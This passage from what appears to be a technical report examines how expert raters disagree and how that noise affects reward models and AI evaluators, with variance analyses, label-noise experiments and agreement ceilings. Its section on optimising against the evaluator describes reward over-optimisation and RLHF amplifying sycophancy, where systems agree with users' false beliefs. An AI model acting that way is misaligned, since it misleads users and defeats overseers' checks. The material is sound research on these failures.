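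Their own figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. With labels of 0 and 1, the squared difference between two labels is 1 if the physicians disagree and 0 if they agree, so it averages 0.22. For two independent ratings of a case, this average is twice the variance within the case, so that variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. Subtracting the physicians' share leaves the last column below.

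| Source of variance | Published model | With cases separated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's severity | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Case, beyond its criterion | no estimate | 23% |
| Remaining disagreement | part of the 81.8% residual | 59% |

On these figures, about 39% of the variation in a single physician's label reflects something other physicians would also see. Treating the whole residual as noise would lower that share to 16%.

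Differences in overall severity explain almost none of the disagreement among the physicians, unlike among the psychiatrists. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so correcting for each physician's general harshness would achieve little. Physicians did seem to differ in how strictly they applied particular criteria. When the researchers added a term for combinations of physician and criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the total variance, about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. Psychiatrist C showed a similar pattern, rating harshly on boundaries and leniently on harm.

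Predicting which cases physicians will dispute proved difficult. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed significantly. A model using simple features such as answer length did slightly better than guessing, but models using the full text did not. Borderline answers caused more disagreement than clearly good or bad ones. This was partly because the researchers measured quality from the same labels that define disagreement, but a weaker effect remained when they left out the case in question. Borgohain and Mariathas cite independent support from a study of breast biopsies, in which pathologists' diagnoses matched the reference 75% of the time overall but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category.

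Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Borgohain and Mariathas call uncertainty "reducible" if it comes from missing context or unclear wording, and "irreducible" if medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
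| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds that a case is disputed are 28 to 72 when information is missing and about 13 to 87 when there is no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, although the interval does not exclude a modest effect. This is plausible because two physicians can both think the evidence on a treatment is mixed and agree that a good answer should say so. If neither knows whether the patient is pregnant, they may assume different things and disagree about the same advice.

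It is unknown whether physicians would agree more if they had the missing facts, because nobody added the facts and collected new ratings. Among HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, those about seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%. These criteria probably came up more often in conversations with missing information, so some physicians may have disagreed about whether the AI should have asked a question. To reduce that disagreement, they would need a clearer criterion, not a fuller patient history. The type of uncertainty also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of that variation would remain even if adding facts and clarifying criteria both worked.

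### What happens when a second committee reviews the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how consistently experts judge papers by sending the same submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if each had accepted the same share of papers at random. About half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

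Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the people who had overseen the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In other cases, the committees valued a contribution differently, or one had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

The developer of an evaluator should treat these kinds of disagreement differently. A borderline paper needs a score near the middle, because a yes/no target exaggerates a small difference. If the committees value different things, the developer may need to decide which values the evaluator should follow. If only one committee has found a broken proof, its verdict is better, and averaging the two verdicts weakens it. The votes alone don't reveal which kind of disagreement occurred. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous,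 but the two reached opposite decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence also split up the variance of about 6,000 review scores. Unlike the HealthBench model, theirs includes a term for the item being rated, which here is the paper. The variance was 1.28 for the paper, 0.24 for the reviewer's general severity and 1.27 for the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After correction for severity, about half of the variance in scores was common to reviewers of the same paper.

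The estimate of 0.50 for the reliability of a single reviewer's corrected score is probably too high. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, it implies a reliability of 0.75 for the average of three reviewers, so the averages of two such committees should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with the 0.50 for individual reviewers rather than the 0.75 for committees. With three reviewers, a correlation of 0.55 implies a single-reviewer reliability of only 0.29. The first-round correlation in 2021 was 0.575, with typically four reviewers per paper, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.25. Both reliabilities are close to the psychiatrists' overall 0.27.

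A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on one committee read each other's reviews and talk, so any judgment they come to share, even a mistaken one, looks like an effect of the paper's quality. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that at ICLR, a similar conference, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the 2025 discussion period. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between separate committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, had to use ICLR scores from after discussion, and attributed 38% to 58% of their variance to the papers. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted disagreement on 22% of the papers that reached a decision, but the real committees had disagreed on 27%.

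Disagreement can also seem to grow when reviewers have not changed. Arbuzov and colleagues studied ICLR ratings from before any discussion and estimated that the correlation between two ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2025 and 0.19 in 2027. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper agreed slightly more, as the variance among their ratings fell from 2.27 to 2.05. The variance between papers fell by much more, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers received clearly high ratings. Reliability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between items, so it drops when the items become more alike. An expert panel that reliably separates a weak model's answers from a strong model's may therefore look unreliable when comparing answers from several strong models.

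Experts seem to find it especially hard to rank the best work. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between accepted papers' review scores and their citation counts. Among rejected papers, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Citations are a crude measure of merit, but both results suggest that reviewers were better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work.

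Experts outside machine learning show the same kind of disagreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) covers 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in fields that include medicine, physics and the social sciences. When one set of reviews ranked one paper above another, a second set gave the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Different people could review the two papers, so some of the inconsistency arises because some reviewers are harsher than others.

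### What separates high agreement from low

Experts can also agree almost completely. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting set tasks that call for a report of several pages, and wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task. They then judged whether AI reports met each criterion. Two other people with the same expertise repeated 1,127 of these yes/no judgements, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912.

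The table roughly compares the agreement to expect from single ratings in the main cases, after allowing for chance. The agreement statistics differ between cases, so only large gaps mean much.

| Source | What the experts judged | Single-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench | Whether a report meets a criterion written for that task | 0.91 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Three qualities of emotional support | 0.40 to 0.80 |
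| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a general criterion | about 0.39 |
| NeurIPS, 2014 and 2021 | The overall merit of a paper | about 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Eight qualities of a mental health reply | 0.09 to 0.30 |

ProfBench's raters had much narrower decisions to make than the psychiatrists and physicians did. One criterion for a finance report is whether it "States that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile" (IFFIm raises money for vaccines on the bond market). A rater needs financial knowledge to recognise the point in unfamiliar wording, but does not have to decide how good the report is. Expertise doesn't explain the differences in agreement, because the psychiatrists and physicians were at least as well qualified for their tasks as the ProfBench professionals were for theirs. ProfBench's subject matter isn't simple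 either, since its tasks were meant to defeat the best models of mid-2025.

HealthBench also uses a yes/no format, so the format alone does not ensure agreement. Its 34 criteria cover 29,511 cases, nearly 900 each on average, and physicians must work out what a criterion requires in each conversation. Each ProfBench criterion, by contrast, applies to a single task. Reviewers also checked the ProfBench criteria before use and marked 41% of them as needing improvement at some stage. This review probably removed many ambiguities of the kind found in the psychiatrists' boundaries scale. In HealthBench, value-laden wording was associated with more disagreement but explained only about 1% of it.

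Raters also agree more when the differences between items are obvious. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very small and old language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Many of the questions concerned facts or mathematics, and such a weak model probably gave many plainly wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than ProfBench because Tiwari doesn't describe the raters as experts, and correlations that high are unusual on such a fine scale.

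No study here varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so their relative importance is uncertain. Still, comparing ProfBench with the psychiatrists suggests that much expert disagreement arises when people have to weigh several qualities to reach one score. ProfBench leaves that weighing to the professional who writes the criteria and decides how important each one is. The kappa of 0.912 measures agreement only after the criteria are set, not whether a second finance expert, given the same task, would have written the same list.

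## What an evaluator learns from inconsistent ratings

An evaluator trained on ratings as inconsistent as the psychiatrists' or the conference reviewers' can still be accurate, because mistakes unrelated to the content of the outputs mostly cancel out in a large dataset. The number of mistakes matters less than whether they correlate with some feature of the outputs, such as length or a confident tone. If they do, the evaluator learns to score that feature as if it were part of quality.

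### Random errors

Suppose that raters compare two responses, A and B, and accidentally record the wrong winner at a rate $e$ that is the same for every pair. Let $p$ be the probability that A would win without such slips. A is the recorded winner if it won and nobody slipped, or if it lost and somebody did:

$$p'=p(1-e)+(1-p)e=(1-2e)p+e$$

With $e=0.2$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.6 becomes 0.56, and 0.5 stays the same. As long as $e$ is below 0.5, probabilities move towards one half without crossing it, so the response that should win more often still does.

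Inconsistent ratings require more data. An error rate of $e$ multiplies A's lead over an even chance by $1-2e$, while the random error in an observed win rate falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons. Detecting the smaller lead as reliably as before therefore takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons. This multiplier is 2.8 at an error rate of 0.2, about 6 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

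Random errors also shrink the gaps between scores. With $e=0.2$, no response can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, and under the Bradley–Terry model an 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points. For two responses that raters compare directly, the data can't support a larger gap, however much the responses differ in quality.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose that raters still get 10% of comparisons wrong, but all the errors fall in the one pair in eight that sets a confident wrong answer against a hesitant right one. Raters pick the wrong answer in 80% of those pairs, so $e$ is 0.8 there and the right answer's chance of winning drops from 1 to 0.2. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the evaluator more consistent in scoring confident wrong answers above hesitant right ones.

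Rater severity can distort scores in a similar way. Suppose Ana still scores one point too high and Ben one point too low, and they divide up the outputs of two systems whose work is equally good, with a true average of 6 out of 10. One system writes terse notes and the other full paragraphs.

| Ben's share of the terse outputs | Ben's share of the full paragraphs | Average score, terse | Average score, paragraphs | Learned penalty for terseness |
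|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

The evaluator receives the text but not the rater's name, so it learns to predict low scores for terse writing. The penalty equals the difference in severity (2 points) times the difference in Ben's shares (0.6 in the middle row). It doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so a dataset a hundred times larger would have the same penalty, only measured more precisely.

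In the middle row, a terse report that deserves a 7 gets about 6.4, and a report in paragraphs that deserves a 6 gets about 6.6. Training a system on these scores will teach it to write in paragraphs. Such imbalances can easily arise if each expert rates one system's outputs in a batch. Assigning outputs to raters at random removes the imbalance on average, as does having the same person compare both systems' outputs, but neither helps if Ana and Ben both dislike terse writing.

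### Experiments with artificial noise

Researchers usually test the effect of bad labels by corrupting good ones. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the winner and loser in 30% of the pairs in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models based on four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of the accuracy reached with the original labels. The researchers concluded that all the datasets were fairly robust.

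The share of original accuracy that a reward model keeps overstates its performance, because guessing is already right 50% of the time. If a reward model is right 70% of the time with the original labels, one that keeps 78.9% of this accuracy is right only 55% of the time, while guessing would keep 71%.

The lowest figure came from the HH-RLHF dataset, whose original labels Shen and colleagues suspect were noisier. Added errors do more harm when labels are already noisy, because the factors $1-2e$ for independent sources of error are multiplied together. If 20% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random gives a factor of $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, which corresponds to an overall error rate of 38%. Training then needs about 17 times as much data as it would with perfect labels, up from 2.8 times before the flips.

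Predicted probabilities also moved closer to 0.5 as the noise increased, as the formula implies. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, this reduced the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy) from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used labels that also record how strong a preference is. They took comparisons from HelpSteer2, which are rated from −3 to 3, and replaced a share of the labels with random values from that scale. They then trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict the labels and tested it on two benchmarks where guessing scores about 0.5. The second column below gives an estimate of how many labels favour the wrong response after the replacement, assuming that the original labels were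 correct and contained no ties.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels favouring the wrong response | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

When half the labels are random, only about a fifth of all labels mislead the model, because three of the seven possible random labels favour the right response and one is a tie. This makes the model's score of 0.757 less remarkable than it sounds. The drop in accuracy is still not trivial, since it is as large as the difference the researchers found between their own training loss and an older one, which also averaged 0.757 on the original labels.

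The same researchers report that their method withstands "systematic" errors, but they tested it by moving labels one level up or down with equal probability, so the errors averaged out to almost nothing. Moving every label this way left the RewardBench average at 0.846. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference, because "slightly better" becomes either "better" or a tie. A test of systematic error would move the labels in one direction, or move them only for outputs of a certain kind. The scores also fluctuated, from 0.808 with 75% of labels moved to 0.846 with all of them moved, so differences of a few points may be chance.

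Sun and colleagues made the errors more realistic by making them depend on how close the two responses were. A large existing reward model took the place of human raters and labeled 40,000 comparisons, with overall error rates from 5% to 38%. The team then used each evaluator trained on these labels to pick the best of 500 responses, and checked the picks against the large model's scores. Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors increased, their performance fell more than that of simple classifiers, which predict whether a response would win without considering the response it is compared with. An error on a close pair does little harm because the response chosen is only slightly worse.

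If a developer knows roughly how often labels flip, they can correct for it by using the formula for $p'$ to convert the model's predicted probabilities into what they would be after flipping, then comparing those with the labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests a method of this type on three datasets with injected flips. The method reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.080 on the first, from 0.120 to 0.117 on the second and from 0.089 to 0.083 on the third. These gains are small, and the correction would not help in the case of Ana and Ben.

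The standard way to add artificial noise is to swap the labels on a fixed share of pairs chosen at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents this as a model of human annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps are a reasonable model of noisy annotations, but they don't reproduce the pattern noise that subjective raters also produce, such as psychiatrist C's low marks for replies without an explicit disclaimer. The method also treats the original labels as correct. When the test labels come from the same raters as the training labels, an evaluator that has learned those raters' shared biases is scored as correct when it reproduces them.

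### When a model beats the judge it copies

A learned evaluator can be more accurate than the people who supplied its ratings. Psychologists discovered this long before reward models existed, using a method called judgemental bootstrapping. They fitted a simple formula to an expert's judgements and used the formula in place of the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, modeled the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' results on a personality questionnaire. The patients' actual diagnoses, psychosis or neurosis, served as the right answers. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

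Twenty-five of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than their psychologists did. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the patients still beat their psychologists in 72% of comparisons on the remaining patients.

An equation from the study of judgement shows where the gain comes from:

$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

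The psychologist's accuracy is $r_a$. $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the questionnaire scores predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums, so it is high if the psychologist gives the scores roughly the right weights. $C$ measures any insight the psychologist has that a weighted sum can't express.

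The formula applies the psychologist's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. For the average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, which gives 0.31. Multiplying by the psychologist's $R_s$ of 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and insight beyond the formula adds back about 0.05.

Goldberg attributed the inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which this report calls occasion noise. A formula removes this noise because nothing in the questionnaire predicts whether the psychologist was tired. But stable habits too complicated for a weighted sum to capture also lower $R_s$, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from removing occasion noise.

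Later work supports a modest benefit. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) presented evidence that even crude formulas, such as ones with equal weights, predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

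*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and also found an overall benefit, with no clear difference between experts and novices. The benefit was smaller when the right answer was itself a subjective judgement or a test score. In one of the studies, formulas modelling doctors' decisions to prescribe antidepressants did slightly worse than the doctors when an expert guideline was the standard. Judging quality without an answer key is closer to that case than to Goldberg's diagnoses.

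Another difference is that a large reward model, unlike a sum of 11 numbers, can memorise individual labels, including their noise. Afsharrad and colleagues report that one of their models predicted the exact preference level for 60% of its training pairs but only 30% of new ones. Developers therefore can't assume that training filters out noise as it did for Goldberg.

Bootstrapping adds little once a panel's ratings are averaged. The average of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the formula had little noise left to remove, and it lost some of the panel's insight. An evaluator trained on single ratings may likewise beat a typical rater but do worse than a panel.

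Neither method removes a mistake that the experts share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too. In his data, the best weighted sum for predicting the diagnoses reached 0.46, while the one fitted to the panel's average reached 0.33. Both used the same 11 scores, so the difference comes from the weights that the panel gave them.

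### Optimising against the evaluator

So far the evaluator has only scored existing outputs. When a developer trains another system to earn high scores, the outputs change, and errors that were rare in the original data can become common. Over-optimisation occurs when the evaluator's scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls.

Random label errors contribute to over-optimisation because they never average out completely in a finite dataset. Some responses get scores that are too high by chance, and a search for the highest score tends to find them. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise to the evaluator's training data lowered the true reward reached by every optimisation method tested. A separate model standing in for human judgement measured the true reward. In the same paper's human evaluation, which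 had no added noise, a system trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had improved after 79 steps but declined severely by step 158, although the learned evaluator's scores rose throughout.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and its scores served as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller evaluators on these comparisons, then used the evaluators to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward grew very slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the distance a system should move from its starting behaviour grows only with $\log M$, and moving further risks over-optimisation.

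When Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy, 33.6% of the labels changed, yet the reward still followed nearly the same curve. The theory also predicts the same growth with noisy labels once there are many comparisons. These results are encouraging only for random errors. The researchers drew each label error independently, with more errors on close pairs, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Their experiment had no errors common to all raters, because a single model defined both the labels and the truth.

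*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the clearest analysis of shared errors. It examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief. The analysis starts from the usual training goal, which rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the original system. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the evaluator's score and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Any behaviour that is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ therefore becomes more common.

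To put numbers on this, suppose that every agreeing response scores $d$ points higher than every correcting one. If $a_0$ is the original share of agreeing responses, the share after training, $a_\beta$, satisfies

$$\frac{a_\beta}{1-a_\beta}=\frac{a_0}{1-a_0}\,e^{\beta d}$$

A mild preference among raters can lead a system to agree with false beliefs in nearly all its answers. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 62% of the time ($d=0.5$) and the original system agrees with false beliefs in 20% of its answers. That share rises to 29% with $\beta=1$, 65% with $\beta=4$, and 93% with $\beta=8$.

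The effect of weak optimisation depends on the average strength of the raters' preference, measured in log-odds, rather than on how many comparisons favour each side. Suppose that raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine cases out of ten, and prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones, so optimisation initially makes the system less sycophantic.

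Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they used a reward model to pick the best of $N$ responses, sycophancy increased with $N$ on those questions and decreased on the rest. Optimisation therefore amplified the reward model's existing bias, which favoured correcting the user on most questions.

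The experiment shows that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward models' scores. Because it begins with finished reward models, it doesn't show that the bias came from the raters, though they remain a plausible source. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. They also suggest that raters who share a user's misconception will reward agreement with it. Experts trained in one school of thought could do the same.

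Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of agreeing responses, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example above, the penalty would be $d$. This only works if someone has noticed the bias and there is a reliable way to detect agreement.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training removes the mistakes reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones reviewers miss, often because of unnoticed biases the reviewers share. They discuss AI systems that do AI safety research, but their argument applies wherever human approval is the training signal.

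Suppose a system makes 90 errors that experts would catch and 10 that they would miss. If training eliminates nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second, 19 errors remain, and experts would miss more than half of them. The system has improved a great deal, but an expert's approval is now weaker evidence that any remaining errors are minor. The number of errors that experts miss grows only if those errors also earn higher scores, as agreement did in the sycophancy example. A confident claim that no expert thinks to check might well earn a higher score.

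Bowkis and colleagues present this as an argument, not an experimental result. They also note that most fields eventually correct such errors because later research or real-world events expose them. This correction is weakest for work that has no known right answers to check against.

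## How rater disagreement limits what an evaluator's test score can show

Developers usually test an evaluator by comparing its scores with expert ratings held out from training. Those ratings contain the experts' errors too, so even an evaluator that judged every output perfectly would not match them perfectly. The best score it could get is called the agreement ceiling. A correlation of 0.57 with experts might be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on the ceiling.

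### The ceiling for correlations

Suppose that each target $t_i$ is the average of $k$ experts' ratings, and that it equals the item's quality $q_i$ plus an error unrelated to quality. A perfect evaluator would output $q_i$. The covariance between $q$ and $t$ is then just the variance of $q$, so

$$\text{corr}(q,t)=\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(q)\,\text{Var}(t)}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(t)}}=\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

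where $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average. Two independent panels of $k$ experts would correlate only $\rho_k$ with each other, because both sides of that comparison are noisy. The perfect evaluator adds no noise of its own, hence the square root.

An imperfect evaluator with scores $f$ loses the same proportion, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the experts' errors:

$$\text{corr}(f,t)=\text{corr}(f,q)\,\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

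Dividing the test correlation by the ceiling therefore estimates how well the evaluator's scores correlate with quality itself. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives figures for SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries, produced by 16 systems from the same 100 news articles. Three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5. For coherence, the reliability of a single expert was 0.559, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to 0.792 for the average of three. The square root of that, 0.890, is the ceiling on an evaluator's expected correlation with the experts' average. An LLM judge with 32 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.568. Dividing by the ceiling to correct for unreliability in the experts' average gives $0.568/0.890$, or about 0.64.

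The table shows what the same formulas predict for panels of other sizes. The fourth column is the predicted correlation between one additional expert's ratings and the panel's average.

| Experts in the target | Reliability | Ceiling | One further expert | This judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.927 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

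The judge's score rises from 0.48 to 0.61 even though the judge is unchanged. Two papers may report different correlations for their evaluators only because the number of expert raters differed.

The corrected figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. SummEval's experts could see one another's first scores before settling their final ones, so the reliability estimate is probably too high. However, one expert's coherence scores correlated 0.722 with the average of the other two, above the 0.63 that a single-rater reliability of 0.559 would predict. This is probably because the reliability estimate mixed scores from different experts and so counted differences in severity as noise. But because the same three experts rated every summary, a constant difference in severity can't lower a correlation with their average. Working back from 0.722 instead gives a ceiling of about 0.92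 and a corrected correlation of 0.62. The choice of estimate hardly matters here, but it would if the experts differed more in severity.

The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated matters more. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which raters get 90% of yes/no labels right. A classifier that is always correct matches the raters' labels 90% of the time. So does one that copies all of the raters' mistakes and makes an equal number of its own, although it is right only 80% of the time. The labels alone can't distinguish the two. If the same experts supplied the training ratings, the evaluator may well have copied their mistakes, in which case correcting its score for "noise" will overstate its accuracy and can even produce a correlation above 1.

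Rater disagreement sets a lower bound on an evaluator's expected mean squared error. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives this bound for tests of audio and video quality. It equals the variance among individual ratings of the same item, averaged over items and divided by the number of ratings per item. If the average variance is 0.6, a reward model tested on averages of three ratings can't be expected to get below 0.2, and one tested on single ratings can't be expected to get below 0.6. When a dataset contains only average ratings, the variance is unknown, so Pieper and Voran estimate the bound using a simple statistical model of how people rate items. In 18 tests that did include the variance, these estimates agreed closely with the bounds calculated from it.

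### When some items are noisier than others

The calculation above gives every target the same reliability. Real datasets are often less tidy. Two experts might rate one memo and ten another, and some memos provoke much more disagreement than others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates the noise separately for each item and then averages it:

$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{V-N}{V}},\qquad N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{m_i}$$

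$V$ is the variance of the items' average ratings, $n$ is the number of items, $s_i^2$ is the variance among the ratings of item $i$, and $m_i$ is its number of ratings. $N$ is the part of $V$ that comes from noise. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

The square of this ceiling should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split the raters of four existing datasets into halves and compared the halves. His method differed most clearly from older ones on MovieLens, a dataset with between 5 and 583 ratings per film. The two halves had a correlation of 0.728. Cumlin's squared ceiling, calculated from one half, was 0.719, while ICC(2,k), which requires the same number of ratings for every item, gave 0.898. On a speech dataset with exactly eight ratings per clip, both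 methods came within about 0.02 of the actual correlation. The refinement therefore helps mainly when the number of ratings per item varies a lot.

The formula wrongly treats a constant gap between experts as noise. The lenient and harsh experts ranked four reports identically, but their scores were always two points apart. Their average scores are 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a perfect evaluator would match them exactly. But $V$ is 0.33 and $N$ is 1, so the formula gives the square root of a negative number. When the same experts rate every report, it makes sense to subtract each expert's average score before applying the formula.

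Cumlin also used the ceiling to diagnose an evaluator that predicts how people will rate the quality of a speech recording. The last column below adds the correction for attenuation.

| Recordings | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Restricted to part of the frequency range | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| With bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

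Noisy ratings account for part of the drop in correlation on recordings with bursts of distortion. If the corrected correlation had stayed at 0.92, the measured correlation on those recordings would have been about 0.64 instead of 0.39. The rest of the drop doesn't necessarily show a special weakness in the model, because errors of the usual size would also lower the correlation if those recordings are all of similar quality.

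### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

On comparison tasks, an evaluator can agree with experts more often than experts agree with one another. When two experts disagree, either may hold the minority view in their profession, whereas a perfect predictor would always choose the majority view. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement between experts and 66% between experts and the automatic grader, so the grader's agreement with experts could rise by more than the five-point difference.

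Let $p$ be the share of experts who would prefer the more popular of two pieces of work. Two independent experts agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An evaluator that always picks the more popular piece matches a single expert with probability $p$, which is at least as high as the rate at which two experts agree. The size of the gap depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs of work.

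| Spread of disagreement | Two experts agree | Perfect predictor matches one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison splits the profession 82 to 18 | 71% | 82% |
| 42% of comparisons are unanimous, 58% split evenly | 71% | 71% |

In the first case there is always a majority view, so a perfect predictor can do better than another expert. In the second it can't, because nobody can predict a coin flip. The true ceiling is between 71% and 82%, and GDPval's grader was between 5 and 17 points below it. Three experts would be unanimous 56% of the time in both cases, so measuring that doesn't help tell them apart. Four experts would be unanimous 46% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second, so distinguishing the cases this way would take a lot of ratings.

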